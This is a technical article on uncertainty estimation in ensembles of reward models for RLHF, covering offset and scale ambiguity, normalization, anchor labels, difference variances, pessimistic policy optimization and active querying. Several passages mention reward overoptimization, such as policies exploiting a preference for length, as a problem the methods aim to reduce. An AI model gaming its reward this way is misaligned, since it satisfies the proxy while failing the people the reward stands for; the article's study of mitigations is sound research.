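| Coefficient | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
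| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, but reduced it on easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs. The model in the first row is a public checkpoint from another group, so other differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

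They then used the model with a coefficient of 0.001 to train a small language model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, against 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 2.59% before reinforcement learning. The average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337. The gain in win rate is small, but the shorter responses suggest that the policy was exploiting a preference for length less. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the gold score kept rising late in training with the regularized model but stagnated with the ordinary one.

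None of these experiments measures disagreement within an ensemble. Judging by its formula, the penalty should bring members to a common overall level, but their offsets on individual prompts could still differ considerably.

Hong and colleagues also tried normalizing inside the loss, by dividing each pair's gap by $\sqrt{r(x,y^+)^2 + r(x,y^-)^2}$. This ratio does not change when both scores double, and it is largest when they are exact opposites, so it controls both scale and offset. But it cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, which limits the predicted preference to 80%. Reward models trained this way underperformed on all four kinds of test data, and the limit may be one reason.

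### Standardizing over a whole dataset

The oldest of these schemes in deep reinforcement learning comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The researchers usually trained three reward predictors on different bootstrap samples, normalized each one independently and averaged the results. They also normalized the reward used for reinforcement learning to zero mean and constant standard deviation, noting that comparisons don't determine its additive constant.

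Subtracting one constant per predictor removes much more of the ambiguity in that setting than it does for language models. The clips came from the same task but usually started in different states, so comparisons linked different parts of the task in a way that comparisons within prompts do not. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same total to any two clips of equal length, so it doesn't affect how they compare, and normalization removes this freedom. Christiano and colleagues also gave all episodes the same length, because early endings would have leaked information about the task. The fixed length also meant that adding a positive constant to every step would not reward the agent simply for surviving, as it would in a game that can end early.

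Their ablation study changes six parts of the method, including the ensemble itself, but not the normalization, so it provides no direct evidence of how much independent normalization helped.

For language models, Afrin and Shihab use the formula $(r_j - \mu_j)/\tau_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are judge $j$'s mean and standard deviation. They keep the calibration data separate from the data for search, training and final evaluation. They use the same $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ for every prompt, so the formula does not remove differences in offset between prompts.

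Standardizing each member's scores over the whole dataset can even create a disagreement about scale. Suppose two members agree on every gap within every prompt, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts. Their offsets vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 for the first member and 3 for the second, so their standard deviations over the whole dataset are 1.41 and 3.16. Dividing by these turns a gap of 2 into 1.41 for the first member and 0.63 for the second. The results differ only because the members' arbitrary offsets vary by different amounts.

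Centring the scores within each prompt first avoids this. Developers can then divide all of a member's centred scores by one number, such as their standard deviation over many prompts or a temperature fitted to held-out comparisons. The temperature is better when the data determine the scale, because it preserves the relationship between score gaps and preference probabilities.

### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

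*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among responses when scorers disagree, standardizes each scorer separately for each prompt. It collects repeated scores for all the candidates, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This removes the scorer's offset and scale, even if they vary between prompts, but the system needs all the candidates before it can normalize any of their scores.

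Dividing by the standard deviation inflates trivial differences. Suppose a member scores two candidate responses 2.01 and 2.00, which amounts to predicting an even split. The standard deviation, with a divisor of $n-1$, is 0.0071, so the standardized scores are 0.71 and −0.71. Scores of 7 and 2 would give the same result. If a second member scores the same responses 1.00 and 1.01, the two members seem to disagree as strongly as if they had been nearly certain of opposite preferences.

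Division can also produce disagreement where there was none. In the three-member example, every member scores $y_1$ 1 point above $y_2$. Member A's scores are the most spread out because its score for $y_3$ is so high, and C's are the least. Dividing each member's scores by their spread changes the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ to 0.80 for A, 1.22 for B and 2.12 for C.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further in suppressing small differences. It trains software agents with scores from comparisons of several attempts at the same task, grouped by outcome. After standardizing the scores within each group, it sets values near zero to zero and caps large ones. Setting values to zero removes small deviations in a group with a wide spread, but it can't detect a group in which all the attempts are almost equally good, because standardization has already stretched their differences to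 the usual size. In a group of two, the standardized scores are 0.71 and −0.71 unless the original gap is extremely small.

Adding a large enough constant to the standard deviation before dividing gives better protection. With a constant of 0.5, a gap of 0.01 gives standardized scores of about ±0.01, while a gap of 4 gives ±0.60. But the constant has the same unit as the scores, so the result depends on the member's scale again.

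### Ranks

Replacing scores with their ranks removes offset and scale, along with any other distortion that preserves the order. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores. A gap of 0.01 and a gap of 5 both become a difference of one rank if no other candidate lies between the two responses.

When ranks are averaged, the order of two responses can depend on which other candidates are included. Suppose one member scores response P 0.1 points above Q, and another scores Q 3 points above P. With only these two candidates, their average ranks tie. Three more responses are then added, which the first member scores between P and Q and the second scores below both. Counting from the bottom, P now has ranks 5 and 4, and Q has ranks 1 and 5. P's average rank is 4.5 and Q's is 3, although the members' scores for P and Q haven't changed and Q still has the higher average score.

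Afrin and Shihab warn that a rank transform alone doesn't justify adding scores from different judges. If a judge's raw scores have no meaningful intervals, they recommend learning a mapping to a common target. One option is isotonic calibration, which uses held-out data to fit a non-decreasing curve from the judge's scores to the target values. But this requires a target with a meaningful level, which comparisons within prompts don't provide.

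### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues supply a level through labels on single responses. Their reward model is the Gaussian one, which learns both a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for the quality of each response, and for which comparisons leave offset and scale free. Each anchor label records whether a response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the probabilities of exceeding them are

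$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q_k$. The two equations then have a unique solution:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose a response exceeds the thresholds −1 and 1 with probabilities of 84% and 50%, respectively. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 2$ and $r = 1$. Comparisons can determine the scale of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so one threshold is enough to fix its offset.

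The formula is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities when a response is far from the thresholds. For example, probabilities of 99.9% and 99.5% give a mean of about 11, and raising the second to 99.7% increases the mean to about 17. Anchor labels therefore work best when many responses fall near the thresholds, but an optimized policy may produce responses beyond both.

Fang and colleagues minimize the loss on comparisons plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels. They prove an error bound with a separate term for each dataset, so more comparisons can't fully make up for too few anchor labels.

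Existing datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They took scores from the reward model Skywork or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They subtracted the average score over the training set and placed the thresholds at a low and a high quantile. The labelling model's arbitrary offsets can carry over into the labels, as they can when a model labels cross-prompt comparisons, so the new model's zero may match the labels without being a true zero.

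The experiments used four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark for 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of them.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, shares of votes as labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Gaussian without anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian with Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% |
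| Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as the Bradley-Terry models, and its learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. With a smaller model and half the anchor labels, the method still beat nearly all the baselines. The gains were less consistent on PPE-P, a second benchmark. After training on MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model with vote shares reached 59.3% there, compared with 58.2% for the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version.

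Fang and colleagues also used the models to select responses and to train a policy, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-n selection on 500 prompts, all the anchored versions beat the baselines. Ranking responses by a low quantile of their predicted quality, which subtracts a multiple of $s$ from $r$, worked better than ranking them by a higher one. During PPO, the anchored models performed well throughout, while the Gaussian model without anchors and the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels soon led to overoptimization.

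These results support the use of anchor labels, but identification may not be the main reason for the gains. The labels came from strong models and the baselines did not receive them, so some of the improvement could come from learning to match those models' judgments of quality. A fairer test would give the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model, or use labels that fix the level but carry little other information about quality.

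The experiments also concern the spread of people's opinions within one model, not disagreement among ensemble members. Training every member on the same anchor labels should bring their offsets together on prompts like the labelled ones, but it would also make the members share the labelling model's mistakes.

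## Uncertainty measures that do not depend on offset or scale

Developers don't need to choose a zero for each ensemble member if they measure disagreement with a quantity that offsets cannot change. The simplest such quantity is the variance, across members, of the score difference between two responses. Votes and rankings depend on neither offsets nor scales, but they discard the strength of each preference.

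### The variance of a difference

Let $V(y)$ be the pointwise variance of a response. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference variance is

$$D(y,y') = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y) - r_i(y')\big) = V(y) + V(y') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(r_i(y),\, r_i(y')\big).$$

Each member's offset cancels when one of its scores is subtracted from the other. Changing the offsets can change all three terms on the right, but not their total. The three-member example gives these values, apart from rounding:

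| Pair | Before the shifts | After the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ and $y_2$ | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 2.67 + 2.67 − 5.33 = 0 |
| $y_1$ and $y_3$ | 0 + 2.67 − 0 = 2.67 | 2.67 + 0 − 0 = 2.67 |
| $y_2$ and $y_3$ | 0 + 2.67 − 0 = 2.67 | 2.67 + 0 − 0 = 2.67 |

Whatever their offsets, the members agree on the score difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and disagree on the difference between $y_3$ and either of them. Computing the variances of these differences requires no extra scores. If five members score 100 candidates, the resulting 500 scores determine the difference variances of all 4,950 pairs.

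The sum of the difference variances over all pairs of $n$ candidates equals $n$ times the sum of the centred variances. In the example, $n$ is 3 and the two sums are 5.33 and 1.78. Centring therefore preserves the total disagreement up to the factor $n$, but each response's share of it depends on which candidates are included. The offset also cancels from any weighted sum of scores whose weights sum to zero, such as the change in expected reward when a policy moves probability from some responses to others.

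The variance of the gap between two rewards still depends on scale. If every gap doubles, the variance quadruples. Dividing the standard deviation of the gap by its mean removes a scale factor common to all members, but not differences in scale between them. For members with scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, this ratio is 41% for every pair, even though the members rank every pair the same way. Removing the offset also does not make a small ensemble's variance estimate more precise or reveal an error that all members share.

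### Intervals built for each response separately

The preference bounds in *RewardUQ* combine the separate intervals for two responses. If $u(y)$ is the members' standard deviation for a response and $\beta$ is the chosen multiple, the bounds on the gap are

$$\bar r(y) - \bar r(y') \;\pm\; \beta\,\big(u(y) + u(y')\big).$$

Across members, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{u(y)^2 + u(y')^2 - 2\rho\,u(y)\,u(y')}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. This equals $u(y) + u(y')$ only if $\rho = -1$, meaning that members who rate one response unusually high always rate the other unusually low. Offsets push $\rho$ towards 1 because they move both scores together. If the two standard deviations are equal, using separate intervals for the scores makes the range for the gap $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$ times as wide as it should be. This factor is 1.4 at $\rho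 = 0$, 4.5 at 0.9 and 14 at 0.99.

Correlations this high do occur. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained in 2024 have correlations of about 0.92 on Chat-hard and 0.99 on Reasoning, assuming that scores for rejected responses vary as much as scores for accepted ones. Separate intervals would then be about 5 times too wide on Chat-hard and 14 times too wide on Reasoning.

The remedy is to compute the gap between the two rewards for each ensemble member, then take the mean and standard deviation of those gaps. In the shifted example, this gives a preference of exactly 73% for $y_1$ over $y_2$, with no spread, instead of the range from 5% to 99% that separate intervals produced.

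### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head replaces the ensemble with one model and a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. The language model stays frozen and turns a prompt and response into a list of features $z$, and the score is $\theta^\top z$. Before training, each weight in $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision $\lambda$, where precision is the inverse of variance. After training, the weights have approximately a joint normal distribution with the precision matrix

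$$H = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

Here $w = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference probability, so comparisons with $p$ near $1/2$ get the most weight. The uncertainty of a response's score is $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$.

The matrix contains only differences between features, while the formula for $u$ uses the features of a single response. This matters when a feature has the same value for both responses in a pair. Suppose 100 training pairs all concern cooking, so a cooking feature equals 1 for every response. A second feature, for clarity, is 0.5 for one response in each pair and −0.5 for the other. The clearer response wins 73 times, so the clarity feature gets a weight of about 1. If $w$ is left out, as in *RewardUQ*, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the precision for clarity is 100.1 and the variance of its weight is 0.01. The cooking feature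 cancels in every difference, so its precision stays at 0.1 and the variance of its weight stays at 10, as before training.

Two new cooking responses have clarity 2 and 1. The gap between them is 1, so the model predicts a preference of 73%.

| Calculation | Variance | Range for the preference, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each response separately | 10.04 and 10.01 | 10% to 98% |
| Difference between their features | 0.01 | 72% to 74% |

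The 10 extra points of variance reflect real uncertainty about how much cooking responses are worth, which no comparison between responses to the same prompt can reduce. This uncertainty is irrelevant to the choice between the two responses, and developers can remove it from $u$ by replacing $z$ with $z - z'$ in the formula, where $z'$ holds the other response's features.

The size of the extra variance depends on the prior, which developers choose. *RewardUQ* searched over values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1, and at 0.001 a shared feature of size 1 would add 1,000 to the variance. With $n$ comparisons, its prior is also $n$ times weaker in the uncertainty calculation than in training, because the training loss averages over comparisons before adding the penalty on the weights, while $H$ sums over them.

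Leaving out $w$ saves recalculating the whole sum each time the weights change. But $w$ is never more than 0.25, so without it the standard deviations are at most half their correct size for features that the data cover well. In the example, the standard deviation for clarity is 0.1 when it should be 0.22. The cooking feature's variance is 10 either way, so leaving out $w$ increases the irrelevant share of the uncertainty.

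### Pessimism relative to a reference

The same mismatch arises when developers use the uncertainty to choose a cautious policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a linear reward learned from comparisons. They bound the error of the estimated weights by a multiple of $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. But they measure this error with a matrix of feature differences like the one in $H$, so an error in the weight of the cooking feature adds nothing to the measured error, however large it is.

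Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, to make them identifiable. If every response has its own weight, this is the usual constraint that the scores sum to zero. With general features, the constraint leaves some offsets undetermined, because raising one shared feature's weight and lowering another's by the same amount changes neither the sum nor any predicted preference.

Their pessimistic approach judges a policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any plausible weights. Let $f_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's responses and $v$ a *reference vector*, which is subtracted from them. The pessimistic value is

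$$(f_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; b\,\sqrt{(f_\pi - v)^\top H^{-1} (f_\pi - v)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated weights and $b$ sets how cautious the estimate is. In the first term, subtracting $v$ lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it does not affect which policy is best. In the second term it does. Compare two policies for cooking prompts, one with an average clarity of 2 and one with an average clarity of 20, far outside the training data. Without a reference, their penalties are $3.17b$ and $3.74b$. The uncertainty about cooking dominates both, so the penalty barely separates a familiar policy from an extreme one. With $v$ set to the features of a cooking response of clarity 1, the penalties are $0.1b$ and $1.9b$.

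The reference must share the features that should cancel. If prompts vary, $v$ can be the average features of reference responses to the same prompts. The penalty then measures uncertainty about how much the policy improves on those responses.

Pessimism can be necessary even with unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about which responses the data cover, the loss from their pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. They also construct cases in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large $n$ is, because it can pick a rarely compared response whose score is too high by chance.

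*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, AdvPO, trains a policy against the least favourable last-layer weights of the reward model within a confidence region, after subtracting the average reward of reference responses. The reference responses can be good responses from annotators or samples from the starting model. The objective has the same form as the pessimistic value above, with the average features of the reference responses as $v$.

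They justify the subtraction differently, as a step that is meant to keep the method from being too pessimistic. Their proof shows that the subtraction pulls the policy towards the reference responses, which helps if those responses have a positive true reward on average. Comparisons cannot establish whether they do, because adding a constant to the true reward can change the sign of that average without changing any preference. Cancelling shared features is a better justification because it holds for any zero point.

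AdvPO also builds its matrix from the features of single responses instead of differences:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \big(z^+ z^{+\top} + z^- z^{-\top}\big).$$

All 200 training responses in the example have the cooking feature, so $M$ gives its weight a variance of only 0.005, although the comparisons contain no information about it. For cooking prompts, subtracting a reference removes the problem. But if the shared feature is politeness and the policy learns to write rude responses, the policy and the reference differ in politeness. $M$ gives this difference a variance of 0.005, while $H$ gives it 10, which is appropriate because no training pair tested what politeness is worth. The proof that justifies $M$ adapts a result from problems in which each choice has its own observed reward, and that result does not carry over to features that cancel within every pair. Developers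 therefore need to use differences both in the matrix and in the quantity whose uncertainty they calculate.

Zhang and colleagues do make good use of covariance by applying a single penalty to the policy's average features. They prove that this penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties for each response. If half the responses have one more unit of an uncertain feature than the reference and half have one less, the average difference is zero, so a mistake in that feature's weight would not change the policy's average reward. The single penalty is therefore zero, while separate penalties would apply to every response.

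### Quasi-variances

Some methods need one uncertainty per response, which a table of difference variances doesn't provide. Statisticians have the same problem when they report the estimated effects of several categories, because the ordinary standard errors depend on which category serves as zero. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, describes a solution called *quasi-variances*. These are numbers $q(y)$, one per item, chosen so that

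$$q(y) + q(y') \approx D(y,y')$$

for every pair. One can then add them as if the items' errors were independent. The calculation minimizes the squared differences between the logarithms of the two sides, which keeps the relative errors similar for small and large variances. It uses only difference variances, so the choice of zero has no effect.

With three items the match is exact, and the first quasi-variance is

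$$q(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(y_1,y_2) + D(y_1,y_3) - D(y_2,y_3)\big].$$

In the three-member example, the quasi-variances are 0, 0 and 2.67, both before and after the shifts. They assign all the disagreement to $y_3$, whereas centring assigned 0.30 to each of the other two. These values solve the equations, although the software could not fit this case as it stands because the logarithm of a zero variance is undefined. With only two responses, infinitely many pairs of quasi-variances add up to the variance of their difference, so no data can show which response is the uncertain one.

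Cattelan illustrates the benefit of quasi-standard errors with the preferences of 303 Viennese students among six universities. With Stockholm's score set to zero, St. Gallen scores 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with ordinary standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. Treating these errors as independent would give the difference a standard error of 0.062 and suggest no clear preference. The quasi-standard errors, 0.030 and 0.031, combine to 0.043, which makes the difference about two standard errors. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of zero can affect a p-value. In a taste test of six chocolate puddings, the sixth brand differs from the first with a p-value of 0.05 but from the average brand with a p-value of 0.11, although its quasi-standard error is the same in both analyses.

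The approximation is usually good for fitted statistical models. In Firth's analysis of damage to five types of cargo ship, it gives the standard errors of all ten differences between types to within 1%. For the four construction periods, the error reaches 6.5% for simple differences and 9.5% for the worst weighted combination. Firth and de Menezes (2004), in *Quasi-variances*, give conditions under which the approximation is exact and report high accuracy in various settings.

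Quasi-variances are harder to apply to ensembles of reward models. Five members can disagree in at most four independent directions, while independent errors in 16 responses would produce disagreement in 15, so quasi-variances cannot reproduce every difference variance in such an ensemble. They also fail when members differ mainly in scale. Suppose three responses have common scores of −1, 0 and 1, which each member multiplies by its own scale. The difference variances are then proportional to 1, 1 and 4, and the quasi-variances to 2, −1 and 2, but a single response cannot have a negative variance. Before using quasi-variances, developers should check their sums against the actual difference variances.

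### Disagreement about preferences

Comparing predicted preferences instead of scores also removes the offset. For each pair, developers can compute how much the predicted probability $\sigma(r_i(y) - r_i(y'))$ varies across members, using the variance. In the example, the variance is 0 for $y_1$ against $y_2$. For $y_3$ against $y_1$, the members predict 88%, 12% and 50%, which gives a variance of 0.097.

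Probabilities still depend on scale, but in a different way from score differences. The members with scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give these results:

| Gap in $u$ | Members' predictions | Difference variance | Variance of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73%, 88%, 95% | 0.67 | 0.0085 |
| 10 | 99.3%, 99.995%, over 99.999% | 16.67 | 0.00001 |

As the gap grows, the variance of the differences rises, but the variance of the probabilities falls by a factor of more than 800. If the aim is to predict the next annotator's choice, the variance of the probabilities is the right measure, because all three members are nearly certain. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward gap of 15 justifies moving much further from the starting model than a gap of 5, and the probabilities barely show that disagreement.

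A related measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Let $p_i$ be member $i$'s predicted probability, $\bar p$ the average prediction and $h(p)$ the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. The disagreement is

$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i h(p_i).$$

The appendix to *RewardUQ* gives this decomposition alongside the one for variances. The result is the expected information one more label would provide about which member is right, so it is a natural candidate for choosing queries. It is 0.53 bits if half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, and zero if all predict 50%.

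Votes also remove scale. Each member votes for the response it scores higher, which no positive rescaling can change, and the share of members in the minority measures disagreement. But votes ignore the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Gaps of 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 produce the same split as gaps of 5, 5 and −5, although in the first case the members agree that the responses are almost equally good. Gaps of 0.1 and 5 count as complete agreement despite their difference in size. Votes are also coarse in small ensembles. Five members can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and if they guessed independently, they would still be unanimous on one pair in 16 on average.

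Rankings extend votes to longer lists. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two members order alike minus the share that they order differently. Members A and B in the example agree on one pair out of three, so their correlation is −1/3. Another measure is the variance of a single response's rank, but this depends on the other candidates. In the example, the variance is 0.17 for $y_1$, 0.22 for $y_2$ and 0.72 for $y_3$, so the disagreement about $y_3$ affects the values for the other two, as it does with centring.

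For best-of-n, the most relevant measure of disagreement is whether ensemble members choose the same winner. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two equally accurate reward models often chose different winners from 16 candidates. Differences in offset or scale could not have caused this, because they don't change which candidate a model scores highest. But this measure also counts members as disagreeing when their winners are nearly equal in quality, so the loss from choosing the wrong one may be small.

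### Distances between whole reward functions

Developers may also want to know how similar two members are overall. The size of the difference between their scores doesn't measure this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the difference is large between a reward and a large multiple of it, which rank all policies the same way, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank all policies in opposite orders.

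Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC, which works in two steps. It first removes potential shaping, the freedom to add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. For single responses one can set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. Shaping then only subtracts a function of the prompt, and the first step becomes centring within a prompt:

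$$c(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[r(x,Y)\big].$$

The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of centred scores, over many prompts and responses, and converts it into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. In the three-member example, it is 0.35 between A and C, 0.71 between B and C, and 0.91 between A and B. Changing the members' offsets or multiplying all of a member's scores by a positive number does not change these distances. But the correlation can change if a member's scale varies from prompt to prompt.

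The result depends on the responses used for centring and for the correlation. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC can evaluate learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. The problem would be severe for language models under the original definition, which draws actions without regard to the state. For example, it would pair a prompt about tax with poems and recipes.

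STARC metrics suit language models better because they allow centring on a policy's own responses. One version subtracts the expected value of continuing with a chosen policy. For single responses, this is the ensemble member's average score over that policy's responses to the prompt. The metric then divides the adjusted rewards by their overall size and measures the distance between the scaled rewards. This distance is exactly twice the EPIC distance if both use the same responses and weights, and STARC uses Euclidean distance.

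The two papers prove different guarantees for their distances. Gleave and colleagues give an upper bound on the reward lost by optimizing one reward function when another is correct. The bound includes a factor $K$, which must be at least how often an optimal policy produces a response divided by how often that response appears in the data used for the comparison. If an optimal policy always gives a response that has a probability of one in a million in those data, $K$ is at least a million and the bound is useless unless the distance is almost zero. They note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. Skalse and colleagues obtain both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss by defining their metrics for one known environment and considering all pairs of policies. They show that EPIC provides neither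 bound under their definition of loss.

These distances can show which ensemble members are nearly identical, but not which responses the members disagree on. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting larger groups more, since several methods produced similar results. Group size is weak evidence when the models share training data or a base model, because a shared error also puts them in one group.

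### Which measure keeps what

| Measure | Unaffected by offset | Unaffected by scale | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise variance | No | No | How scores vary together |
| Difference variance | Yes | No | Which of two responses is uncertain |
| Uncertainty relative to a reference | Yes | No | Uncertainty about the reference itself |
| Quasi-variance | Yes | No | Some pairwise detail with more than three responses |
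| Variance of predicted probabilities | Yes | No | Differences between near-certain preferences |
| Votes | Yes | Yes | Strength of preference |
| Ranks | Yes | Yes | Strength of preference |
| EPIC and STARC | Yes | Yes, for one scale per member | Which responses are in dispute |

Difference variance is the best default when the data determine the scale, because differences in scale between ensemble members then partly reflect real uncertainty. Votes or ranks are safer when the members have incompatible units, as with reward models from different developers.

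### How uncertainty methods compare in practice

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of ways to produce these uncertainties. It tests four methods: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian linear head. The base models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The paper tests the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. It chooses settings on the UltraFeedback dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, repeats the training on two other datasets, and evaluates the results on RewardBench.

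The main score rewards confident correct predictions, those whose intervals do not overlap, and penalizes confident mistakes. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of all comparisons that are confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

$$\frac{t}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

No method was best in every setting. The choice of base model and its size mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model and so depend less on the quality of its initial features. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Gains shrank as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.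 Calibration was reasonable overall, with average errors in predicted probabilities typically below 0.10, but the bounds from the small heads became much worse at 32 billion parameters.

These rankings reflect the quality of the uncertainty itself only a little. A model with 80% accuracy that reported no uncertainty would score 0.40. A model with the same accuracy that was confident in half of its correct predictions and only a tenth of its mistakes would score 0.42, although its uncertainty would be far more useful. Limiting calibration error when choosing settings offers some protection against overconfident intervals, but none against intervals that offsets have made too wide, because the error for the bounds counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside them.

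The comparison also used separate intervals for every method, so it partly measures how well each method suppresses offsets. The Bayesian linear head did well even with the uncertainty from shared features included. Its intervals used a multiplier of 0.5, compared with 2 for the small heads and dropout. This may be because its unadjusted intervals were too wide, but the paper does not test this explanation. Calculating uncertainty from feature differences might change how the methods rank.

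The paper argues from the algebra of the loss that arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviations of uncentred ensembles. Yet the search for the best settings selected a centring penalty of zero for some of the ensembles of small heads. Offsets may have been small in those ensembles, or other settings may have compensated for them. The paper does not compare otherwise identical ensembles with and without the penalty, or test any of the methods in reinforcement learning.

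## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Labelling takes a lot of time, so developers want to label the comparisons that improve a reward model most. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, take over four years of full-time work. In *active querying*, developers train an ensemble on a small labelled set and use its disagreement to choose the next comparisons from an unlabelled pool. They add the new labels, retrain the ensemble and repeat. This saves labels only if a new label can reduce the disagreement that led developers to ask for it, and comparing responses to the same prompt cannot reduce disagreement about offsets.

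### Labels that cannot settle the disagreement

Suppose developers can label one of two pairs, each with its own prompt. Three members give these scores:

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Sum of pointwise variances | Difference variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | −1, 3, 1 | −2, 2, 0 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Tax | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A rule that selects pairs by pointwise variance picks the cooking pair. But every member already predicts that 73% of people prefer the first cooking response, so a label pushes all three gaps in the same direction. The loss doesn't bring the members' levels closer together, so the variances stay about as high as before and the rule picks the cooking prompt again in the next round. The tax pair, where a label would help to decide between the members, stays unlabelled.

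Removing labelled pairs from the pool does not solve the problem, because any other two responses to the cooking prompt have the same offsets. The Bayesian linear head has the same problem. In the earlier example, the variance of its cooking weight was still 10 after 100 cooking comparisons, and more of them would not reduce it.

The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained in 2024 suggest that choosing comparisons by pointwise variance could misdirect labels. This rule would select Chat prompts last, although score differences between responses varied most across the models on those prompts.

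### The criteria in use

In the table, $p_i$ is member $i$'s predicted probability that people prefer the first response, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $h$ is entropy. For criteria that score each response separately, $u$ is the standard deviation of a response's score across members and $\beta$ is the chosen multiplier for $u$.

| Criterion | Formula | Affected by offsets | Affected by scale |
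|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of predicted preferences | $\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)$ | No | Yes |
| Entropy of the average prediction | $h(\bar p)$ | No | Yes |
| Expected information gain | $h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i h(p_i)$ | No | Yes |
| Split vote | Share of members in the minority | No | No |
| Uncertainty of a feature difference | $\sqrt{(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')}$ | No | Yes |
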